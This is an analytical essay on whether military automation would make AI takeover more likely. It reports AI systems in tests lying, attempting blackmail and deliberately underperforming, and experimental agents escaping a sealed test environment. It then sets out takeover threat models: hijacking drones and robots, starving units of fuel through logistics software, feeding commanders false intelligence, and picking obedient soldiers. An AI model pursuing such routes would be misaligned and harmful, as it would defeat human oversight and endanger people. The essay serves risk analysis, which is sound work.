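# Military Automation as a Means of AI Takeover

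## The argument and the terms it uses

Military automation means using machines for tasks that military personnel used to do, such as aiming weapons, moving supplies or passing on orders. Armed forces pursue it to act faster and to put fewer of their own people in danger. Some researchers who study the risks of advanced AI think it could also help an AI system take power from humans. Such a system would today have no soldiers, weapons or supply lines, but a military that ran largely on machines might provide all three.

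### Misalignment and takeover

A *misaligned* AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Its behaviour is unintended but competent, like that of an employee who steals from the company. A system that merely performs badly is not misaligned. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, imagines a system whose designers want it to make money on the stock market. If it loses money because it misjudged a share price, it is bad at its job, but nothing is wrong with its goal. A possible real case of misalignment dates from summer 2026, when, according to the commentary *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026), two experimental agents built by OpenAI escaped a sealed test environment and hacked another AI company of their own accord.

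Carlsmith argues that such a system would have reason to seek power because power is useful for nearly any goal. A planning system can usually achieve more of what it is after with more money, more computers and fewer people able to switch it off. Even a system with mundane goals could therefore have a reason to gain power over people, and to resist when they try to take it back. Carlsmith thinks this sets the problem apart from ordinary technological disasters such as nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not adapt to defeat the cleanup.

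*AI takeover* means that AI systems gain control over human society that humans can no longer reverse. A single system might do this, or many competing systems might. Carlsmith compares the second possibility to the position of chimpanzees, who are powerless against humans even though no single human or institution rules the world.

The same discussions often use the looser phrase "loss of control". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) finds that most writers use it for takeover by capable misaligned systems. The paper's own definition starts from control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. Takeover requires something to gain power and keep it against people who want it back, which raises the question of force.

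### Weapons, logistics and command

Military automation comes in three kinds, and they replace different people.

Weapons automation means having machines find, select or strike targets. The US Army's ground-based Patriot system is a long-standing example. Its computers track aircraft and missiles and can fire interceptors at them.

Logistics automation covers supply, transport and maintenance. Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley* that the Pentagon's Maven Smart System now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting.

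Command automation covers the staff work of gathering reports into one picture, proposing plans, assigning tasks and transmitting orders. Maven is the obvious example of this too, since it began as a tool for this sort of work. It has more than 100,000 users, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

Maven, a product of the software company Palantir, has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the US military used to analyse data, according to the Pentagon AI chief quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Pentagon is also reorganising around machines that fight. In autumn 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to oversee drones and AI.

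A logistics program cannot fire weapons, but a force without fuel soon has to stop fighting. A command program does not operate weapons itself either, but its output directs the people and machines that do. An AI system that controlled only one of the three would therefore have less than an army. Maven's user count also shows that a hundred thousand people still work in the process. The software has taken over some of their tasks but has not, so far, removed them.

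### The five premises

Carlsmith lists things that would help a misaligned, power-seeking system gain power, including money, hacking, influence over public debate, and automated infrastructure (factories, laboratories, weapons systems, drones, vehicles and electrical grids). He thinks that, other things equal, a misaligned system could control automated infrastructure much more easily than infrastructure that needs human labour.

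Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize a state, works out the military side of this thought with a human plotter in mind. A coup today requires soldiers who cooperate. With enough autonomous machines, a plotter would not have to persuade anybody. Put a misaligned AI system in the plotter's place, and the argument runs like this:

1. A misaligned system seeking control over human society would need physical means: the ability to move, destroy, guard or hold things in the world by force, including the supplies that keep this up.
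2. It lacks those means now, because people supply them and people can refuse.
3. Military automation removes those people.
4. Air gaps (the absence of any network connection between a computer system and outside networks), fragmentation (the division of armed forces into systems that cannot readily command one another) and varied suppliers will not keep such a system from the weapons.
5. Civilian routes to power are not so easy that the military one is irrelevant.

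Therefore, military automation makes AI takeover more likely.

The need for physical means rests on the claim that cleverness is not enough. A system might be superb at finance and persuasion and still depend on a data centre whose electricity somebody can cut. To make its control irreversible, it must at some point be able to stop that person. It could get other people to do this, and Carlsmith mentions payment, promises, persuasion and threats as ways an AI system might obtain human labour. Hired guards are physical means, but they can quit, talk to a journalist or change sides once they see what the work is for. The second premise therefore depends on people's ability to refuse. It would be false if it said that a misaligned system could never get a human to do anything for it.

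The argument requires "removes those people" to mean that armed forces lose their human bottlenecks, the steps that only people can perform, so that their refusal stops the whole action. The phrase could also mean that armed forces will employ fewer people, which is probably true but settles little. A force could cut nine tenths of its personnel and keep every bottleneck, or keep most of its personnel and lose the few whose refusal would have mattered.

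An AI system could use a fully automated force only if it could gain access to it. Forethought concedes that it may seem implausible for an attacker to hack enough military systems at once to stage a coup, but replies that someone with a large lead in AI-driven hacking might discover many vulnerabilities in many different systems at about the same time.

A misaligned system could capture a military force by breaking in from outside, but the military might also install the system itself. *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), an essay from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes AI "scheming", in which a system secretly works against its user, as a new kind of insider threat for armed forces.

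War could make the insider problem worse. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that states worn down by long conflicts may use AI to fill roles in intelligence, coordination and decision-making that they lack people for. Each role gives an AI system affordances (the permissions, connections and information that let it act), which a misaligned system could use for hidden ends. They call this the most speculative part of their work and decline to quantify it. They also say the effect could reverse if AI assists human decision-makers without replacing them and the humans can still intervene.

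The fifth premise is a comparison, and it is easy to misread as the claim that civilian routes are hard. A little probability makes it clearer. Suppose a misaligned system tries to take over. Let C be the event that some civilian route would work, and M the event that the military route would. Then the chance of takeover is

P(C) + P(M and not C).

Military automation affects the second term. If civilian routes would nearly always succeed, that term is close to zero however many drones anyone builds, and the conclusion may still be true but matters little. The term can be larger if civilian routes would often fail, so the premise requires a reasonable number of cases in which money, persuasion and hacked factories would not be enough but an army would.

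The same formula shows a weakness in the conclusion as it stands, because even a rise from 10 per cent to 10.01 per cent would count as "more likely". A defence ministry would want to know the size of the increase. The five premises do not give that size, only the factors it depends on, which are how many bottlenecks are removed, how reachable the machines are, and how often the civilian routes would have failed.

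### What the argument does not assume

Carlsmith's argument requires a dangerous system to have three properties, none of which depends on consciousness. The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy. It makes and carries out plans based on a model of the world. That model is also good enough to represent what having power over people would achieve. This third property is the most demanding. Carlsmith counts some self-driving cars as having the second, but notes that they lack any understanding of power.

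The argument doesn't require an entirely robotic army either. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could prevent other forces from intervening. That is a fair point about coups, but I hesitate to apply it unchanged to AI takeover.

A human coup plotter who holds the capital with a few battalions relies on the rest of the army, and most of the country, to accept a new human government. An AI system could not rely on that, so it might need far more force to keep power. How much automation would be dangerous is a separate question.

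The argument also leaves open how likely misalignment is. It concerns how much military automation would add to the risk of takeover if a capable misaligned system existed, and if none ever exists, automation adds nothing to that risk. Estimates of the likelihood of misalignment differ widely and change over time. In April 2021 Carlsmith roughly estimated a 5 per cent chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and by May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. CNAS notes that AI systems in test settings have lied to users, attempted blackmail and deliberately underperformed, which is some reason to think the likelihood of misalignment is above zero. Someone who thinks misalignment is very unlikely can still accept all five premises, and will conclude that automation increases a very small risk.

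### Takeover, malfunction, escalation and coup

Public discussion of military AI tends to run several dangers together. They differ in who is acting, and for what.

A *malfunction* is a weapon failing at the task its users gave it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft. Humans were "in the loop" both times, but according to CNAS, automation was part of why they didn't understand what the system was doing. After the second shootdown, the US military effectively took Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion. Patriot did nothing to prevent this, and it had no goal that being offline would frustrate. A misaligned system that understood its situation well enough would have a reason to behave well until nobody could take it offline.

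*Accidental escalation* is a slide towards war between states that neither government planned. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed that a false intelligence report circulated through the US military in spring 2026, during the US war with Iran. The report, which an analyst had prepared with the help of AI, said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces were preparing to board the ship. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, adds that military planes were already in the air before anyone found the error, and that one source believed the incident had "almost started a war". According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), the story rests on four anonymous sources. Exactly how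 the analyst used AI is not public.

Keating contrasts this case, in which no machine had goals of its own, with rogue AI, and suggests that the behaviour of the humans who work with these systems may be the bigger risk. He may well be right that this danger is closer. But the incident also bears on takeover. Under the second premise, people are a barrier because they can refuse. People who trust a false report have no reason to refuse, and a misaligned system could exploit that by writing such reports on purpose.

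An *AI-enabled coup* is the illegal seizure of a state by a person or small group with the help of AI. Forethought illustrates it with a fictional Dr Nathan Reeves, who runs a US government AI project and makes every system it produces secretly loyal to him. The military deploys drones, tanks and communication networks with this hidden loyalty. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state. The robots are not misaligned, since they do what their developer intended. The coup also leaves a human in power, unlike an AI takeover.

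However, a human-led coup can turn into an AI takeover. Forethought considers a plotter who relies on AI systems that appear loyal but have their own goals. The coup might well succeed for a time, until the systems seized power for themselves.

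## What physical means a misaligned system has and lacks

To take power from a coup plotter, or from anyone else, a misaligned system would need physical means, according to the argument's first premise. The term covers four abilities:

- *Disabling* something means stopping it from working without wrecking it.
- *Destroying* it means damaging it so badly that somebody has to rebuild or replace it. Killing people also belongs here.
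- *Seizing and holding* a place, a machine or a person means taking control of it and keeping others from taking it back.
- *Sustaining* means keeping up any of these over time, through repair, fuel, electric power and manufacture.

AI takeover is control that humans can no longer reverse. A saboteur may only need to destroy things, but a takeover also requires holding whatever people could use to reverse it, for as long as they might try. Access to software helps far more with disabling or destroying these things than with holding them and sustaining that control.

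### What access to software gives

Disabling is usually the easiest. In February 2026 the satellite internet service Starlink blocked Russian forces from using its terminals. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) reports that this gave Ukraine an advantage in ground robots, because Ukrainian operators steer theirs over Starlink. The company did this without an attack on any Russian robot, by changing who could connect, and an AI system with the same access to the network could presumably do it to either army.

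Software can also cause physical damage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) recounts how Stuxnet, a malicious program made to attack industrial control systems, reportedly damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium plant, which then had to take them out of service. The plant already had the machinery and electricity, so the attackers only had to add harmful instructions. But Iran still had the building and staff, and could install new centrifuges. Stuxnet is at least a concrete example of how code can lead to physical damage. According to the same paper, arguments for a sudden AI takeover typically don't specify how this would happen.

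*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US research organisation RAND, describes a scenario in which an attacker, possibly a misaligned AI system, hijacks civilian robots, driverless vehicles and drones around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. The machines carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks in the area and block the roads and railways. About a million people would be at direct risk, and the country would lose the use of a third of its container shipping capacity. The paper leaves a considerable gap by not explaining where the explosives come from or who loads them. A successful attack would also leave the port burning, so the attacker couldn't use it.

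More destruction would not necessarily fix this. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, that paper's lead author, writes that his team examined whether an AI system could kill every human being. They concluded that even launching all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would most likely leave survivors. Takeover is easier in that it doesn't require extinction, but it does require some means of stopping survivors from taking back control.

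Remotely operated robots have begun to defend military positions. In summer 2025, a single Ukrainian robot with a machine gun defended a road junction for 45 days while its operator sat about 10 kilometres away, according to an army spokesperson quoted in Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). An AI system that could send the same commands could, in principle, also have held the junction, at least until the gun had to be reloaded.

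Taking ground from an enemy looks harder. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe 2026) describes an attack that failed because Russian drones stopped the robots. Axe doubts that the defeat will matter for long, because Ukraine is producing tens of thousands of these machines and a later attack could succeed. He may be right, but an army that wins by replacing its lost robots needs a factory to build them.

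### Supply, repair and replacement

Ukraine has also automated part of its supply. A colonel quoted by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says that ground robots handle 70 per cent of his brigade's front-line logistics. Ukraine's defence minister once reported more than 7,000 ground-robot missions in a month. By August 2026 the monthly total had passed 25,000, according to *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, an article from the Ukrainian state-run outlet UNITED24 Media. That total includes evacuation and combat as well as supply. It counts trips at the front and does not show who loads, charges and repairs the robots between trips.

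An AI system would also have to keep its computers running. They need electricity from a grid that people operate and repair, as a blog post by the research group AI Impacts notes. Their specialised chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, with only a few key firms at each step. Engineers pass on much of the necessary knowledge through apprenticeship. The post concludes that a system that killed everyone tomorrow would probably doom itself.

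One reader fairly objected that the post overstates the difficulty, because its author never tries to solve the problem from the AI system's side. An obvious partial solution is to leave the engineers alive and at work, but the system would still depend on them and have to keep them working.

How long a force can operate without people depends on what runs out. A small drone's battery may last less than an hour, a stock of ammunition a few days, a shelf of spare parts a few months, and a data centre's chips several years.

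### A brigade's drones without its fuel trucks

Suppose a misaligned system gains control of every air and ground drone in an army brigade, but none of the brigade's fuel trucks or repair shops. The numbers and answers that follow are illustrations, not forecasts.

Say the brigade has 1,000 attack drones that can fly only once and 100 reusable ones with enough charge for one flight each. All of them stand armed and ready to launch. This is generous to the system, since a real brigade would keep many of its drones in crates. If people (or other machines) recharge, reload or replace *r* drones a day, the number of flights available over *t* days is

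F(t) = 1,100 + r × t.

Without trucks or a repair shop, the system can't ready drones for another flight, so *r* is zero. It has 1,100 flights in total, whether it uses them in an hour or over a month. If the brigade's support staff worked for it and readied 150 drones a day, it would have 5,600 flights over 30 days.

The system is most dangerous after one hour, when it has the advantage of surprise and could strike the headquarters, the fuel store and most of the vehicles. It could also disable the brigade by refusing to fly for it. Its armed ground robots might hold a few road junctions.

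After one week, the system's remaining air power would depend on how it used its drones in the first hour. If it launched them all, none would still be flying. If it rationed its flights, it could make about 157 a day, but soldiers would have had a week to find the parked drones and remove their batteries. The ground robots would also struggle. The Lowy Institute quotes a soldier whose unit used one supply robot for 18 trips in a month, with 88.5 hours on the move, or about five hours a trip, and people were on hand between trips. A robot standing guard would use less power, but it would eventually run out of charge or bullets.

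After one month the system has very little force left, unless it used its early strength to make the mechanics work for it. Its ability to threaten them is greatest at the start and shrinks with every drone it uses up, so mechanics who understand this have a reason to stall.

A month matters only if somebody is still resisting. A system that struck every brigade in a country within the same hour would face much less resistance, but it would also run short everywhere at about the same time. If the trucks and the repair shop were automated and under its control, *r* would stay above zero until the spare parts ran out. The limit would then be the warehouse's stock, and after that the factory's output.

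### Automated infrastructure and the balance of force

Most of the ways of gaining power that Carlsmith describes are not physical. They include hacking, making money, gaining political influence, running more copies of the system and hiding behind a shell company. Each can help with the others, since money buys computing power and hacking can yield money. But he warns that a system may seek power without getting it. Its success at hacking depends on the defences of the time, and projects that need factories or laboratories are hard to hide.

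A misaligned system could gain physical control through automated infrastructure, including weapons. Other things equal, this is easier to control than infrastructure that needs human labour. To use a crewed tank, the system has to get an order to the crew, and the crew has to obey it. With an uncrewed tank, it only has to get the order through. Other things may not be equal, though, since an army might guard an uncrewed tank's control link much better than it guards radio messages to a crew.

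Carlsmith considers general-purpose robots and fast, flexible automated manufacturing, rather than weapons, the most important kinds of automated infrastructure, because a system that controlled them could build many other things. The brigade example supports this view, since a system with drones but no workshop could not replace the drones it lost.

Copying complicates the first premise. Carlsmith notes that a system that had spread to an unknown number of computers might be very hard to eradicate. It would have no single building to defend, so it could perhaps survive without any physical means. But surviving would not give it control, because people could go on governing themselves while hidden copies ran on their machines. As a last resort, they could shut down large parts of the internet, though this would do enormous harm.

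*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives two reasons why a misaligned system would try to weaken people rather than just look after itself. Many types of power, including military power, are zero-sum, meaning one side gains only what another loses. People would also probably use their power to disable or correct the system, which gives it an incentive to take that power away.

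Military force is relative in a way that money is not. A trading system can get rich while its customers do too, so nobody has to object. But if a new force can beat the national army, the army is no longer in charge, even if it hasn't lost any soldiers. Calling force "zero-sum" is a slight exaggeration, because a war can leave both sides weaker, but the argument depends only on force being relative.

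If what matters is strength relative to human forces, a misaligned system could improve its position by disabling those forces, even if it never commanded a weapon. The more those forces depended on software, the more it could gain. Military automation could therefore help such a system even if it failed to capture the machines, though it would still have to deal with people who had rifles and did not depend on a network.

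Ngo and colleagues sketch two routes to what they call key levers of power. In the first, AI assistants manipulate their users, give them slanted information and take over more and more of their decisions, until the assistants effectively control large corporations. In the second, AI systems design new weapons, hack or persuade their way into factories that can make them, and use them to extort or attack people. As an early sign of the necessary skill, they cite a drug-development AI that researchers repurposed to design toxins.

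A toxin design is only a file, however, so the weapons route depends on having a factory to make the toxin. The paper acknowledges that the details are very hard to predict, and calls deploying power-seeking systems an unacceptable risk even if nobody can identify a specific path. That may be a sensible attitude to the danger as a whole, but it doesn't help a defence ministry judge how much any particular drone or supply robot would add to it.

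### Affordances

A military can hand an AI system part of what it lacks by giving it affordances. In their August 2026 paper, Kempkey and colleagues describe three mechanisms by which these could make loss of control more likely:

- *Information*, such as sensitive military data or internal messages, lets a misaligned system build a more accurate picture of its situation.
- *Power to act*, such as authority to issue commands, lets it pursue its goals more effectively.
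- *Autonomy* lets it act without human approval, so that signs of misalignment may go unnoticed and harmful behaviour may continue for longer.

An AI system that schedules fuel deliveries for several brigades could disable one of them without controlling any weapons. It can see from fuel readings which units will soon be unable to move, and because it issues the delivery orders, it can let one of them run out. If no officer has to approve the orders, the shortage may pass for an ordinary mistake. But if human drivers deliver the fuel, the system can't make them go where they refuse to go. A system's affordances give it physical means only when a person or machine carries out its orders.

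The paper claims that war leads governments to grant AI systems riskier affordances, but acknowledges that this is speculative. It calls for evidence that conflict makes leaders feel more threatened and, separately, that threatened leaders give AI systems more access. The claim also depends on smaller states and armed groups obtaining highly capable AI. The paper adds that AI might strengthen a fragile state by improving its records and coordination and reducing corruption. The three mechanisms are less speculative than the claim about war, since they would work just as well in a defence ministry at peace.

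### Persuasion and money as substitutes

A misaligned system that could pay or persuade people might not need machines for any of this. It might, for example, pay the brigade's mechanics. Carlsmith thinks a system's main route to power could be largely peaceful, such as selling goods and services that people value. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that AI systems without bodies could defeat humanity.

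The usual reply is that mechanics, like hired guards, can stop cooperating, and soldiers have sometimes refused to take part in seizures of power. AI Impacts makes a similar point about the people who supply chips and electricity. A system might persuade or enslave them until it acquired their skills, but it would need all the relevant people, and they live in many countries. That would be much harder than winning over a small group of its own choosing.

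This reply works only if people know there is something to withdraw from. Engineers who think they are serving an ordinary customer will keep working. A misaligned system could use their labour to build the machines that replace them, and they might learn the purpose of their work only once their refusal no longer mattered.

AI Impacts argues that before a system could safely do without people, it would have to test whether it could run a power grid or make chips by itself, and that people would notice such tests much more easily than a hidden goal. That seems right as long as the tests look unusual. But if armies and companies automate repair, supply and manufacturing for their own reasons, they will run many of the same tests themselves, and the tests may not stand out.

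## Soldiers' refusal as a barrier to seizing power

According to the second premise, a misaligned system lacks physical means because people supply them, and people can refuse. Soldiers can refuse, but this is a safeguard only if they do it often enough and early enough to stop a takeover of a country. Soldiers' refusal has stopped some past attempts to seize power but not others. Nearly all of these cases involve human plotters, so they don't apply directly to an AI system.

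### Forms of refusal

Soldiers can refuse an order openly or quietly. The most visible form of refusal is *mutiny*, which *Mutiny in Africa, 1950-2018* (Schiel, Powell and Faulkner, 2022) defines as collective insubordination by troops whose main goal is something other than political power. The paper counts 159 cases, some of which were unrelated to protecting a constitution. In January 2017, soldiers in Côte d'Ivoire seized the country's second-largest city to demand bonuses and better pay. That year's mutinies ended only when the government promised about 8,500 soldiers some $19,000 each. Mutinies are also associated with a higher risk of a later coup.

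*Desertion* means leaving the armed forces to escape danger. Dworschak (2020) points out in *Jumping on the Bandwagon* that one person can desert alone, whereas a mutiny takes coordination. He reserves *defection* for soldiers who leave and then side with the opposition, though other researchers use the word more loosely.

*Slow or partial compliance* is harder to see. *Civil Resistance and Military Dynamics* (Nepstad, 2016) places troops' responses to protest on a spectrum from loyalty to mutiny, with shirking and selective compliance close to the loyal end. For example, a driver might take a longer route than necessary, or a platoon might guard the gate but keep putting off clearing the crowd. Commanders find this hard to punish because they can seldom prove it.

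A soldier can doubt an order or an alarm without disobeying. An officer who asks whether a message is genuine may be doing exactly what the job requires. Such doubt matters a good deal for AI takeover, because a soldier who believes a false message sees no reason to mutiny.

### Coups as coordination problems

Few plotters command enough loyal troops to beat the rest of the army, yet many coups succeed. In *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh examines why, using data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants.

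Singh treats a coup as a *coordination game*, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others choose. Officers don't want to fire on their own army or lose their soldiers in a hopeless cause, so they back the side they expect to win. Singh interviewed officers who had been on both sides of coups in Ghana. Most told him that their own politics had little to do with their choice, according to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017).

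In a hypothetical army of ten brigades, each prefers the lawful government but above all wants to avoid fighting the other nine, so it will join a coup if it expects at least five others to join. With the same soldiers, weapons and preferences, all ten brigades will join if they expect the others to, and none will if they expect the others to stay loyal. A plotter who starts with one brigade has to convince the rest that four more have joined, which is how a few battalions can sometimes be enough to carry out a coup.

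Coup plotters rush to the radio station to make it look as if they already have support. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, describes another method in the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. The plotters call the top commanders to a meeting and announce that everyone present has already agreed to the coup. Nobody dares to object, and each commander takes the others' silence for support.

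In this account, refusal stops a coup mainly when other units see it. The first brigade to refuse publicly barely weakens the plotter directly, but it lowers everyone else's estimate of how many will join. A secret refusal has much less effect. Refusal is fragile for the same reason, since a convincing broadcast could switch an army from refusing to complying within hours.

Singh's critics think he leaves out loyalty. Orbach complains that seven of the book's eight case studies come from Ghana, and offers Tokyo in February 1936 as a counterexample. More than a thousand rebel soldiers had occupied much of the city centre, and some undecided officers were starting to favour them. Then the emperor, whom even the rebels regarded as divine, ordered the army to put the revolt down, and the rebels' support collapsed. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth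 Rabinowitz cites a failed 1967 coup in Ghana from Singh's own material. The plotters controlled the messaging, but loyal mid-level officers arrested them.

The critics seem right that some soldiers care about who is giving the order as well as who is winning. This is mildly encouraging, because an AI could not win these soldiers over by bluffing alone.

### Defection in uprisings

Researchers have also tried to measure how much soldiers' refusal matters when crowds, rather than rival officers, challenge a government. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. It counted only large-scale, systematic failures to carry out a regime's orders as defections. When a regime responded to a campaign with violence, such defections more than quadrupled the campaign's chances of success.

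Nepstad's slides give a far larger figure from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011), the book that grew out of the article. In that figure, campaigns are 46 times more likely to bring regime change if the military defects. If both figures refer to odds, as they usually would in this kind of statistical model, a campaign with a 20 per cent chance of success would rise to 50 per cent with a fourfold increase and to 92 per cent with a 46-fold one. Chenoweth and Stephan corrected some of the book's tables in an erratum of April 2026, so the larger figure needs checking before use.

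The same month, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) wrote in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* that the book misreported some results and that others changed under modest, reasonable adjustments to the statistics. They mainly dispute the claim that peaceful campaigns work better than violent ones, not the claim about soldiers. Chenoweth and Stephan defended the evidence in an August 2026 working paper, listed on Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page.

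Even a perfectly measured correlation between defection and successful uprisings would not show how much defection contributes to success. Defection helps uprisings win, but uprisings that are winning also attract defectors, as Singh's coordination theory would predict. Soldiers prefer not to fight on the losing side, and Dworschak notes that the risk of defection surges once they conclude that the government will fall. In East Germany in 1989, for example, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's decision not to intervene encouraged large-scale defections.

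Soldiers often defect out of self-interest. *Mutiny and nonviolence in the Arab Spring* (Nepstad, 2013) reviews ten factors and identifies two as particularly influential: whether troops receive economic or political benefits from the regime, and whether they think it is fragile. President Hosni Mubarak had enriched Egypt's officers, but his son threatened their assets, and the army abandoned Mubarak in 2011. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) finds that nonviolent campaigns make shirking and withdrawal of support more likely, whereas desertion and side-switching are more likely in violent ones.

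### Moscow, August 1991

On 18 August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB security service, had Gorbachev confined to his holiday home in Crimea. The next day they declared a state of emergency and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in its parliament building. The plotters had the support of the armed forces' leaders and planned to storm the building. According to Orbach, they cancelled the attack at the last moment because they were almost certain that their troops would not obey. The coup collapsed soon afterwards.

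Officers of Alpha, the KGB unit meant to lead the assault, later said they had refused to take part. But the plotters feared much wider refusal than they met. Orbach, following Singh, says Yeltsin's side ran an extensive misinformation campaign portraying the plotters as decrepit generals whose troops were leaving them in large numbers.

Moscow is therefore good evidence that the expectation of refusal can stop a coup. It gives little indication of how many soldiers would have refused, since most never received the order to attack. It also gives some reason to doubt that refusal would stop an AI system. False information helped to defeat the plotters, and a system that controlled an army's communications might be better placed than anyone else to spread it. The system might also be able to tell from the troops' messages how many really meant to disobey, and go ahead if few did.

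### Seoul, December 2024

Late on 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law. Under the constitution, parliament could end it by a majority vote, so the outcome depended mainly on whether lawmakers could get into the chamber and stay there.

Special forces arrived by helicopter. Their commander, Kwak Jong-keun, later testified that Yoon had telephoned and told him to break down the doors and drag out the people inside. Yoon denied ordering the removal of lawmakers. Soldiers smashed windows and entered the main building, where parliamentary staff had piled furniture to block them, but they did not open fire or force their way into the chamber. A colonel from the capital's defence command, Cho Sung-hyun, testified that he had told follow-up troops to wait before crossing a bridge over the Han River. About two and a half hours after the declaration, the 190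 lawmakers present voted unanimously to end martial law.

The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office in April 2025, accepted that he had ordered troops to pull lawmakers out. It attributed the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police carrying out their duties half-heartedly. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) reports that lawmakers had to break through a blockade of heavily armed soldiers and police to hold the vote. The seven-year sentence that the Supreme Court upheld in July 2026 was for other offences, such as bypassing his Cabinet and falsifying the martial law proclamation. Yoon was then appealing against a separate life sentence for rebellion.

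Yoon's failed attempt to impose martial law in South Korea is probably the best recent example of slow and partial compliance defeating a seizure of power. It also shows how far soldiers will go before they hold back. They flew to parliament by helicopter and broke in, but mostly declined to remove lawmakers by force. Some of Yoon's forces went further for him. Kim reports that weeks later he illegally used presidential security forces to resist arrest.

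The delay worked because it gave parliament time to act decisively. Soldiers who stalled for three hours during an AI takeover would help only if somebody could use that time, for example to disconnect the system. If nobody knew where the system was running, the delay might achieve very little.

### Petrov's false alarm, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the control centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real, and he reported a malfunction. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and that ground radar had not confirmed the launch. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high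 clouds for rocket exhaust.

Petrov judged whether an alarm was real. He could not launch anything and nobody had ordered him to, so it is misleading to describe him, as people often do, as the man who refused to start a nuclear war. His superiors might have doubted the alarm too. By his own later account he was far from sure, so another officer in his position could easily have reported an attack. A single case is weak evidence of how often people catch a machine's errors, because the cases where they fail may leave nobody to interview.

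Petrov's case illustrates that useful doubt requires time and a reason to think the machine is wrong. The satellite system made a crude mistake and had no control over the radar. A capable misaligned system trying to convince an officer that an attack was under way would presumably report a plausible number of missiles. If it also supplied the radar picture, the officer would have nothing left to check the warning against.

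*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American command strategy in which AI is meant to take in and organise information for commanders. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and communications. Under this strategy, a future officer in Stanislav Petrov's position might see only one account of events, already organised by software.

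### Soldiers who obeyed

In Beijing in 1989, a general's refusal to act against protesters did not stop the army from killing them. When troops first tried to enter the city in May, crowds blocked the roads and the soldiers withdrew. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, told his superiors that he would not lead his troops against the demonstrators. The authorities removed him, and a court martial later sentenced him to five years in prison. His army went in without him, and on the night of 3 June its soldiers and those of other units shot their way towards Tiananmen Square. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to a few thousand.

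Xu was a very senior officer, but when he refused, the leadership found someone else to give the order. In terms of coordination theory, his refusal didn't convince the other commanders that the army as a whole would stand aside. The leadership also had many units to choose from and needed only some of them.

In Bahrain in 2011, the security forces stayed loyal to the Sunni royal family in a country that was 70 per cent Shia. Nepstad attributes this to sectarian favouritism, reinforced by 1,000 troops from Saudi Arabia and 500 police from the United Arab Emirates. In Syria the military split. Alawites made up 11 per cent of the population but held more than 90 per cent of the senior posts in the army, which defended an Alawite-dominated state. Nepstad concludes that soldiers from a dominant group tend to stay loyal, while those ordered to repress their own people have moral objections that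 can outweigh their fear of punishment. A ruler who can choose which soldiers to send will therefore send those likely to obey, and an AI system that handled a country's personnel files could be good at identifying them.

Fear of punishment does not explain every case of obedience. The historian Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes a German police battalion ordered in July 1942 to shoot the Jewish women, children and elderly of the Polish village of Józefów. Its commander offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. Of nearly 500 men, about a dozen stepped forward. More dropped out once the killing began, but the great majority of those assigned to shoot kept shooting.

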